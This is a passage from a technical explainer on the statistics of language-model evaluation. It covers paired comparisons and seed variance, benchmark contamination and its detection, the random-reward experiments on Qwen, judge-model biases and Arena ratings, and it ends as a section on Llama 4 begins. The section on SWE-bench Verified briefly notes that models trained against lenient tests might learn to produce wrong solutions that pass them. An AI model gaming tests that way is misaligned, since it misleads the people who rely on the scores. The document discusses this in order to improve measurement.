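| A right | 390 | 25 |
| A wrong | 10 | 75 |

Checkpoint A scores 83% and checkpoint B scores 80% on the same 500 questions. They got the same result on 465 questions, which don't help to separate them. A answered 25 of the other 35 correctly and B answered 10. The paired standard error is 1.2 points, which makes the 3-point gap 2.6 standard errors. If the checkpoints had answered separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the same gap would be only 1.2 standard errors. Researchers conventionally call a gap significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if the checkpoints were equally good.

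Wang estimates how large a gap has to be to reach that threshold on the 164 problems of HumanEval, for two typical models that solve about half of them:

| | One answer per problem | Many answers per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing reduces the luck with questions and averaging reduces the luck with answers, so using both helps much more than using either.

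The benefit is largest for closely related checkpoints. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. The error in the gap between their scores that came from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error that came from variation in the answers. The gap was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints from each run. For checkpoints this similar, rerun figures like Olmo 3's are a reasonable guide to the noise, even though they leave out the error from the choice of questions.

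### Is a one-point gap noise?

Lambert's rule is that a gap of about one point between the scores in two press releases is noise. This is right on most benchmarks, but much larger gaps can be noise too. Press releases usually give only total scores, so readers can't compare the models question by question. Without that comparison, at around 80% accuracy, a gap has to reach about 5 points on 500 questions to be statistically significant, and about 20 points on 30 questions with one answer each.

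The rule is too strict for very large benchmarks. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so at 86% accuracy a gap of 0.8 points is significant in an unpaired comparison. A one-point lead on MMLU is probably not due to chance, although a difference in the prompts could easily produce it.

Published error bars can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 study by Messing that found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40 to 60% smaller than they should be.

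*Don't Pass@𝑘* proposes estimating each model's success rate with a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true rate, and treating a gap as real when two models' intervals don't overlap. This is more cautious than an unpaired test of the difference, so two models with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. If two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap is 3.9 times that error, while the unpaired test needs a gap of 2.8 times.

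### Repeating the training

Even a very precise comparison of two checkpoints can't show that the training method made one of them better, because scores also vary with the random seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs that fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, with only the seed changed. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Their standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe that the study tested.

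In the run that scored 68.7, the model left out the required answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. The seed therefore seems to have affected how reliably the model followed the answer format, and perhaps had much less effect on its reasoning.

Wang found that the effect of the training seed depends on the benchmark. Among pairs of models that differed only in seed, significant gaps were more common than chance would predict on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and less common on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

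Verma calculates how many training runs each method needs if a comparison is to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of Δ:

runs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds, about 5 points in Verma's experiments. Detecting a 5-point improvement then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point improvement 44, and a 2-point improvement 99. Verma used this calculation to review earlier conclusions and withdrew one, that storing a model's weights in 4 bits did not harm quality, because it was based on a single seed.

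Hardly anyone can afford 99 runs, and scores may vary less between large training runs than between Verma's small ones. A developer who only wants a good model to release can ignore the seed, since a checkpoint that is better because of a lucky seed is still better. The seed matters when the developer recommends the method to others or plans to use it on the next model.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

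Suppose a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average, because it belongs to the checkpoint with the most favorable error. With four checkpoints the excess is about 1.0 point, and with 100 it is about 2.5.

Picking the best run from a learning-rate sweep by its score tends to overstate how good that run is. Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates for Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning. If all four had been equally good and the team had chosen by GPQA alone, the rerun noise of 1.48 points would have made the winner look about 1.5 points better than it was. An average over many benchmarks is much less noisy, so the bias is smaller.

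Choosing by a noisy score is still better than choosing at random. If the true quality of the ten checkpoints also varies with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will score about 2.2 points above the average checkpoint but will really be only about 1.1 points better.

Developers can correct the bias from picking the highest-scoring checkpoint by testing that checkpoint again and reporting only the new score. Averaging the new score with the old one would bring back part of the bias. Rerunning the same questions removes the effect of lucky answers, but the checkpoint may also have happened to suit those questions. Correcting for that requires different questions, ideally from a held-out benchmark.

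While training the search agent, Verma first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset, which gives a standard error of about 8 points. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. With 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Some neighbouring checkpoints also changed places in the ranking, but the same version of the agent still ranked first.

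A drop on the retest was to be expected, because the original scores were peaks, chosen for being high. Verma attributes the drop to the noise of a small test, but noise alone would raise scores on a retest about as often as it lowered them.

Two larger evaluations of the agent's best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Verma suspects a difference in the setup, such as the questions used, the description of the search tool or the way the software extracted answers, and declines to quote either figure as the agent's true average.

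### Building a less noisy benchmark suite

Averaging over benchmarks reduces noise, but one very noisy benchmark can undo the benefit. If nine benchmarks each have a noise of 0.5 points, their average has a noise of 0.17 points. Adding a tenth benchmark with a noise of 5 points raises this to 0.52 points.

Ettinger and colleagues designed OlmoBaseEval, their suite of 43 tasks for base models, with this in mind. It groups related benchmarks by the broad abilities, such as mathematics and code, that changes in the training data usually target. The team also compared each benchmark's signal with its noise. The signal was the spread in scores among ten models trained with similar amounts of compute, and the noise was how much the score varied over the last 50 checkpoints of an older Olmo model's training.

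The team therefore replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full benchmarks where it could. It dropped BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no. It kept CruxEval, which tests how well models predict what a program will do, but took it out of the code average because its noise would have obscured the results of the other tasks. For other code benchmarks, the team sampled more answers per problem.

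Open Evals describes a similar effort by Hugging Face's FineWeb team, which needed benchmarks in nine languages for comparing training datasets. The team trained extra models with different seeds and mostly kept tasks whose average score was more than 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. This ratio is less useful than Ai2's. A task with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 2 would pass, but if the models trained on different datasets all scored between 49 and 51, the differences would be too small to distinguish from noise. The FineWeb team partly made up for this by also checking whether each task ranked the models consistently during training.

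### Marin's rank test

Marin has a public evaluation policy so that outsiders can check its claims about its models. Marin ranked its Snowball model and competing models on every benchmark in the policy, then averaged the ranks. Feuer reports an average rank of 8.13 for Snowball and 8.93 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS; a lower rank is better.

Marin then applied the Nemenyi test, which gives a critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant. The critical difference was 4.14, and the gap between Snowball and GPT-OSS was only 0.80, so the test provides no evidence that Snowball is better.

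A non-significant result from a test of average ranks doesn't show that two models are equally good. Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so the test can miss large differences. In a worked example from *Frequentist Model Comparison*, part of the documentation for the statistics package evaluma, one model leads another by about 20 points on every dataset. The difference is still not significant, because their average ranks differ by 1.3, less than the critical difference of 1.48.

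Feuer's description of Snowball as "GPT-OSS-level" is a reasonable estimate, but the rank test supports it only weakly. If Marin used the same benchmarks to choose among its more than 100 versions of Snowball, that selection probably improved the released version's rank, an advantage GPT-OSS did not have in this comparison.

To show that two models are about equally good, a developer must decide in advance the largest difference that would be unimportant, then measure precisely enough to rule out anything larger. *A Calibrated Instrument* takes this approach, and also compares two samples from the same model to check that its method finds no difference when there is none. Marin would need many more benchmarks to show this with ranks, because halving the critical difference takes four times as many benchmarks.

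## Contamination, training towards a benchmark and held-out tests

Repeating a test averages out luck, but it doesn't help if the model has already seen the questions. Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close copies, in the training data. If a model can solve 60% of new problems of a certain kind and has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, however many times the test is repeated.

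### Contamination and its neighbours

Developers can also raise a score without training on the test questions, and some of the ways they do it are legitimate.

Some benchmarks come with an official training split. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,300 test problems, written in the same style. A model trained only on the training problems hasn't seen the test problems, so its score is a fair estimate of how it would do on more problems like these. But most readers take a GSM8K score as evidence of general mathematical reasoning, and for that purpose the score is too high. Lambert argues in *Lecture 12* that the training splits of GSM8K and MATH are good data, so a developer that doesn't track those benchmarks has good reason to train on them. This is convincing as long as the developer doesn't later compare its score with that of a model that wasn't trained on the split.

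A developer can also train a model on tasks similar to those in a benchmark, or on the answer format the benchmark expects. For example, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on instructions like those in IFBench. Such training is worthwhile because people want models that follow precise instructions, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well the model follows unfamiliar kinds of instructions. Training on the format can make a score more accurate if the model used to lose marks for writing correct answers in the wrong form.

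Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score makes the chosen checkpoint's score too high on average, even without any training on the benchmark. Development would be impossible without such choices, so the remedy is to report a different benchmark as well.

### Searching the training data

The standard way to find contamination is to look for n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words, that appear in both the benchmark and the training data. For n = 8, the 15-word sentence "A train leaves the station at noon and travels north at 60 miles per hour" contains eight n-grams. An exact copy matches all eight, but replacing "and" with "then" leaves no matches, because "and" is the eighth word and every n-gram contains it. The method also raises false alarms when two texts share stock wording.

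In 2024, Ai2 searched popular open datasets while preparing Tülu 3. According to Lambert, it found overlaps between training datasets and benchmarks: UltraFeedback with TruthfulQA, Evol-CodeAlpaca with HumanEval, and NuminaMath with MATH. Developers who had used these datasets without screening them could have accidentally contaminated their models.

Chang and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they screened Rufus-Air's 9.01 million fine-tuning examples for contamination. For ten benchmarks, they took about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each item and flagged any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from one item. For the mathematics and science benchmarks, which they considered most likely to leak, they checked every eight-word phrase and added an embedding search. This search represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers and compares the lists,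 so it can match texts that have similar meanings but different wording.

| Benchmark | Examples removed |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3,321 |
| IFBench | 130 |
| HLE-Verified | 57 |
| IFEval | 21 |
| Mathematics and science benchmarks | 658 |
| Total | 4,187 |

The total is less than 0.05% of the data. All 3,321 matches with Terminal-Bench came from one synthetic collection of command-line tasks.

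The search also flagged 11,874 examples as matching SWE-bench Verified, almost three times as many as the team removed in total. The team traced these matches to generic test code in a single benchmark task, so it kept the examples.

The mathematics and science screening shows the opposite error, with the exhaustive phrase search missing 42 of the 68 confirmed pairs of a training example and a matching benchmark problem (62%). It found 26 pairs, 25 from AIME 2024 and one from AIME 2026. People confirmed the other 42 by reading the examples that the embedding search rated most similar. The 68 pairs involved only 58 different training examples, but the team removed 658 to be safe, since many others were borderline.

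Most of the confirmed pairs were copies of AIME 2024 problems. Rufus-Air's main results use AIME 2025 and 2026, so the copies probably had little effect on them. The results on the other ten benchmarks are less certain because they were checked only with the sampled phrase search, which probably misses reworded copies at least as often as the exhaustive search does. The screening also covers only the data that Amazon added. Rufus-Air starts from Zhipu's base model, and nobody outside Zhipu can search that model's training text.

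### Testing the model for memory

When the training data isn't public, outsiders can look for signs that a model has memorized benchmark problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500 and had them complete the rest. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word for 54.6% of the problems. It also correctly answered 53.6% of them, although it had seen only part of each question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures dropped to 0% and 2%.

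This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained MATH-500 problems. A few successful completions would not have been strong evidence, because the ends of some problems are easy to guess. Llama 3.1 8B completed 10% of AIME 2025 problems exactly when given 80% of each, even though the contest took place after its training.

Another test is to rewrite problems, for example by changing the numbers. A model that has memorized the answers should do worse on the new version. But a lower score may also mean that the new version is harder, and a model that has memorized the method may still do well. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in common benchmark questions were changed. When the questions were retold with a different story, however, it stopped writing the Python code it usually uses to work out its answers.

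Membership inference methods estimate whether a text was in a model's training data, usually from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens. A text that the model predicts unusually well may have been in the training data, or it may just be predictable. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of these methods on Olmo 2, whose training data is public. It measured each method by its AUC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen text from the training data above one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best methods reached 0.68. Curated mathematics was the easiest kind of text to detect. When the two groups of texts also differed in other ways, the AUC of some methods shifted by up to 0.42, so a method can appear to detect training data when it is detecting a difference in date or style.

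In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment by repeating the mid-training of Olmo 2 1B with some documents swapped. A coin flip decided which document in each of 7,814 matched pairs the model would see. They then compared the result with Ai2's own run, which differed only in those documents. Even with this ideal comparison, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents caught only 3.8% of those the model had seen once.

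On a benchmark of 500 questions, 50 of them leaked, such a detector would flag about two of the leaked questions and four or five of the others, so most of its flags would be wrong. Repetition makes detection easier, and the detector caught most documents that the model had been trained on between four and eight times.

Detecting that a whole collection was in the training data is far easier, because small differences add up. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it, or 87 when they used an earlier public checkpoint as the comparison. A benchmark's makers could randomly withhold half of their questions and later check whether the published half is more predictable to models. They would still need a suitable comparison model, which is hard to find for a model like Qwen.

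### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

The most puzzling evidence about contamination comes from reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, which makes a model's better-rewarded answers more likely, and replaced the correct rewards with worse and worse ones. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
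| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each answer) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss, which carry no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Llama and Olmo 2 models, however, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Wu and colleagues blame contamination. They argue that Qwen had already memorized the answers and that the training made it more likely to recall them. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained the same model on them. Correct rewards led to steady improvement, while random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. AIME scores also fit this explanation. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but none of the substitute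 rewards added more than 4.5 on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. Each problem on these tests is worth 3.3 points, however, so even the larger gain is equivalent to only about three problems.

But long arithmetic expressions differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty, so the fact that random rewards fail on them doesn't prove that memorized answers explain the gains on MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, a January 2026 paper, looks for memorized answers inside the network. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to explain.

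Shao and colleagues instead point to the Qwen model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, even though it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right and only 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, which accounts for almost half of the gain. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* also attributes much of the effect to greater use of code.

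Some of the gain may also be due to a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much better without the official chat template, and that much of the apparent improvement only raised the model to the score it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method presented as improving reasoning should at least beat the same model with a better prompt, which requires no training.

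Shao and colleagues, in the February 2026 revision of their abstract, attribute the effect of coin-toss rewards to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much each token's probability can change. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 can never rise far enough to reach the limit, because 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1, but it can fall far enough. Because clipping restricts only the falls for such tokens, random rewards gradually strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

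Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found the opposite. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and the Qwen model often improved without it. Shao and colleagues had failed to reproduce the gain in runs without clipping, but they also report that performance in such runs rises or falls by chance, so a few runs can't show whether the gain depends on clipping.

Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination can't be the explanation, because random rewards helped a distilled Llama model as well. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before the run broke down. But they acknowledge that both the Llama base model and its teacher show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so this result doesn't rule it out. A smaller Qwen model, which may also be contaminated, gained less, which suggests only that contamination isn't enough by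 itself.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. If 8 of 16 answers are right, correct rewards give those answers a combined push of 4 units, while random rewards give them an average push of zero, a loss of 4 units. If 14 are right, the loss is only 1.75 units. The loss is smaller because a strong model has less to gain from correct rewards. This explains why random rewards might hurt a strong model less, but not why they would help it.

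### Random rewards on models with known data

Open training data lets researchers separate these explanations. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints from different points in the history of Olmo 2 7B and tested them on newly generated grade-school mathematics problems. For checkpoints from early in base training, even correct rewards barely helped. For later ones, correct rewards worked but random ones didn't. For checkpoints taken after mid-training had begun, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

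The team then took one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from early in mid-training, and trained both on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination:

| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Score before | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Pretraining checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
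| Mid-training checkpoint | Pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Mid-training checkpoint | Mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The score of 80.0 comes from the best of 16 runs. That run gained 66.5 points and all 16 together gained about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. The last row is better evidence of a general effect, because the gains there can't all come from one run.

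In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. The instruction contains no answers, so it can only have led the model to do something it had already learned.

Lambert goes too far in calling Qwen's gains "only explicable with contamination in the base model", because memorized answers can't explain gains on new problems. But Shi and colleagues report that Olmo 2's mid-training data includes curated mathematics such as GSM8K. The model had already been trained on similar tasks, and random training sometimes made what it had learned more usable. For Qwen on MATH-500, memorized problems and a useful tendency to write code probably both contributed.

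Ettinger and colleagues screened the reinforcement learning problems for Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a version of Olmo 3, against the model's earlier training text, which makes it a cleaner setting for further tests. The screening removes problems that appear in both, but the earlier text can still contain similar ones. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that random rewards could therefore still raise the model's scores, and that such a gain wouldn't by itself prove that test problems had leaked into training.

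Random rewards don't help everywhere. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on open-ended requests. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 11.6 to 12.6 with random rewards and to 37.3 with a reward model.

Researchers who test a new training signal should include a run with random rewards, because random rewards alone can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 20 points. Shao and colleagues repeated two published methods, one that rewards the model's majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but mostly failed on others.

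### Development and held-out suites

A held-out benchmark plays no part in any development decision. For Tülu 3, Ai2 divided its benchmarks into a development suite, which guided its choices, and an unseen suite for testing the finished models. If a change to the recipe adds 8 points on the development suite's mathematics tests but 1 point on the unseen ones, most of the gain is specific to the development tests. Ai2 similarly held back four benchmarks for the Olmo 3 base models until it had made its development decisions.

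Holding out a benchmark doesn't protect it from contamination, because its questions may be in a web crawl even if nobody at the company has looked at a score. Screening the training data for those questions doesn't stop a developer from tuning its training recipe to the benchmark. A benchmark also stops being held out once a disappointing result on it has influenced the next model.

Outsiders usually can't tell which public benchmarks a developer held out. Lambert says that laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations, then report some of the public ones, and that nobody discloses which ones they optimized for. Ai2 is a partial exception. Released weights don't show how often the developer checked a benchmark, and even published training data doesn't show which runs the developer abandoned because of a low score.

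A model's scores on an older and a newer test of the same skill can hint at whether its developer tuned for the older one. In Ettinger and colleagues' results, Qwen 3 32B scores 86.5 on IFEval but 37.3 on the newer IFBench, nearly twice the drop of Olmo 3.1 Think. Alibaba may have fitted its model to the kinds of instruction in IFEval. But IFBench is also harder, and Ai2 had trained Olmo on tasks made to go with it, so the comparison can't show how much either developer tuned for IFEval.

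### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024, had several of these problems. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 page about it. Models had seen some of the tasks in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

Exposure in training raises scores, and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Together, these faults can make the ranking at the top misleading. For example, suppose 50 of the 500 tests require a particular function name that the task never mentions. A perfect programmer who hasn't seen the original solutions would fail those 50 and score 90%. A model that remembers the original code could use the right names and score higher, so the last 10 points would measure memory.

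Some tests are also too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program searched for wrong solutions that would pass. It found one for 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it tried, and for 18.4% with a single attempt. Models that aren't searching for such solutions will produce them less often, but a model trained by reinforcement learning against similar tests might learn to find them.

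Fixing the benchmark would require both better tests, to grade solutions correctly, and new problems, to replace those that models may have seen in training. The current version is still somewhat useful for comparing two checkpoints of the same model, because they share whatever the base model saw. Even then, a higher score may only mean that later training made it easier for the model to recall a solution, as may have happened with Qwen on MATH-500.

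### Fresh and private tests

The simplest way to avoid contamination is to test a model on questions written after its training ended. Qwen's failure to complete LiveMathBench problems shows that this can work. But new questions can resemble old ones, and they don't stay new for long. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, while any model trained today could have seen it many times. One year's contest may also be harder than the next, so scores from different years aren't directly comparable.

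A program can generate unlimited new problems, as Wu and colleagues did with arithmetic. This costs very little, and the answers are certain. But it works only for tasks that a program can write and solve, which excludes most of what people want from a model.

Private tests stay useful longer, but outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. Nobody else can check the answer keys for errors, and the errors found in Humanity's Last Exam suggest that there will be some. If the holder is also a developer, as with Amazon's AI SWE, the tasks may suit its own model. Testing a closed model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers, whereas the holder can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep the questions secret.

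A developer can tune to a test's scores even when the questions are secret. If it can submit ten checkpoints and publish the best result, it gains from luck. The test's holder can limit submissions or keep a second set of questions for the final score, but a second set means writing and checking more questions, and good ones often need an expert.

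## Judge models and human votes

Many different letters could tell a landlord that a tenant is moving out early, so a request for one has no answer key like a mathematics benchmark's or tests like a programming benchmark's. Graders could score each letter out of ten, but one person's 7 may be another's 9. Choosing the better of two letters is easier and doesn't require a shared scale. Developers get such comparisons from judge models and from public arenas, where people vote.

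### Judge models

Arena-Hard, the benchmark of open-ended requests that Amazon used for Rufus-Air, compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Software sends the judge model each request with the two answers, labelled A and B, and instructions on what to consider and how to state a verdict. It then repeats the comparison with the answers swapped. A win rate of 50% means that the model did as well as the baseline.

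Judge models are fast enough to run on every checkpoint, but they have biases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured several of these biases in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). To test for position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of similar quality, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of the pairs and favoured whichever answer came first on 30%. Claude v1 favoured the first answer on 75%. To test for length bias, they padded answers with reworded copies of their own points. GPT-4 preferred the padded version about 9% of the time, while Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred it about 91% of the time.

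"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also compared the judges' verdicts with human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also overrated some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, so the researchers did not consider it proven that judges favour their own answers. These judges are long obsolete, but developers can still run the same tests on any new judge.

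Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias, but no similar fix removes a judge's preference for a certain style. In their work on generative reward models, Chen and colleagues list results on two sets of answer pairs, RewardBench and RM-Bench, the second of which penalizes judges that are swayed by style. GPT-4o picks the better answer in 86.7% of RewardBench pairs and 72.5% of RM-Bench pairs, while a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model drops from 93.8% to 67.3%. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so style may not explain the whole drop. Still, the Skywork model leads GPT-4o by 7 points on RewardBench and trails it by 5 on RM-Bench, so a developer who looked only at RewardBench might choose the judge that is more easily swayed by style.

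### From votes to a rating

The best-known public arena opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for one or declares a tie, and only then sees their names. By May 2025 the site had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models, according to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025).

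A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that reward models use to turn comparisons into scores, to all the votes together. It finds the set of ratings that makes the observed votes most likely. Arena reports them on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

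| Gap in rating | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 40 | 55.7% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

As with a reward model's scores, only the differences between ratings are meaningful. The formula also predicts the results of contests that never took place. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. This prediction can be wrong when C is good at the things A is bad at.

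A rating has sampling error because it is estimated from a limited number of votes. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate after n votes is 50/√n percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point is worth about 7 Elo points, so the standard error of the rating is roughly 350/√n. The 95% interval is therefore about ±22 points after 1,000 votes and ±13 after 3,000.

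In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led the text leaderboard with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4 from 72,099, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. A two-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 50.3%, and the intervals mostly overlap, so this evidence is too weak to call Fable 5 the best model. The intervals are a little wider than the simple formula gives, partly because Arena gives more weight to battles between rarely sampled models, which, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, adds to the uncertainty.

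### Who votes, and on what

The rating is an average over whoever visits the site and whatever they ask. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, describe a user base that leans towards software developers. They cite a released sample of 33,000 conversations, which contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. A 12,000-character limit on prompts kept out long documents.

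The mix of prompts also changes. Singh and colleagues found that the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Suppose a model beats its rival in 60% of English battles and 40% of Russian ones. If Russian prompts go from a tenth of the total to half, the same model's overall win rate falls from 58% to 50%, and it loses a lead of about 56 rating points.

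Voters may also reward answers that merely look good. The data-labelling company Surge AI reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, citing cases where people had preferred an invented fact to a correct answer. Surge AI has an interest in this result because it sells human judgements, which Arena collects from its visitors for free. The votes can't be close to random, or every model would end up with about the same rating, but they could consistently reflect something other than accuracy.

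*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that leaderboards based on human votes measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. This seems right for questions whose answers the voter doesn't know and won't look up. The conclusion is less convincing for code that the voter can run, or for a letter to the voter's own landlord. Arena stresses that its unpaid visitors judge answers to their own prompts, so they know what they wanted.

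One remedy is to rate models on a subset of the votes. In November 2025 Arena added an Expert leaderboard based on the most demanding 5.5% of prompts. Its ratings are less precise because they use fewer votes. A model with 27,189 votes would have about 1,500 on such prompts, which widens the interval to around ±18 points.

### Style control

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site adjusts for style. They add terms to the regression for the difference between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. For length, the term starts from

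(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a tiny one. The regression can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because lengths vary from battle to battle, and the wordier model sometimes gives the shorter answer.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports style-control coefficients of 0.2381 for length and 0.0290 for headings in April 2025. A one-unit difference in scaled length therefore corresponds to about 41 Elo points, and a one-unit difference in headings to about 5. If model X beats model Y in 60% of battles, it leads by 70 points. If X's answers are also one unit longer on average, style control reduces that lead to 29 points, or a 54% win rate.

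The adjustment changed the rankings noticeably when Li and colleagues introduced it. GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B rose. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes the company's rival arena, which also adjusts for loading time, presumably because people dislike waiting.

Some people object to style control because they consider style part of quality. A clear layout helps the reader, and a thorough answer is often longer because it contains more. On this view, style control penalizes models for writing well.

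The objection has a sound statistical basis. If longer answers win partly because they show their working and are more often correct, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of correctness. If half of the 41 points came from correctness, the adjustment would remove 41 points when it should remove only about 20. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give step-by-step reasoning as an example. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control to its search leaderboard by default after finding that style affected votes differently in search.

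Someone choosing a model will usually learn more from the rating adjusted for length and layout, because a user can change both with one sentence in the prompt, and a developer can change them with a little preference training. Neither can add knowledge so easily. Someone who plans to use the model exactly as it comes may prefer the unadjusted rating. A developer should look at both, because a new checkpoint that gains 40 points in the unadjusted rating and none in the adjusted one has probably only become wordier.

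This objection doesn't apply to position, since being on the left of the screen isn't a quality of an answer. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. It found that voters in these battles favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. It corrected for both biases by adding terms to the same regression. The second bias resembles the preference that judge models may have for answers from their own model family.

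### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. An entry called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental took second place in the arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had released. Users of the released version soon noticed that it didn't write the same expressive, emoji-filled answers.

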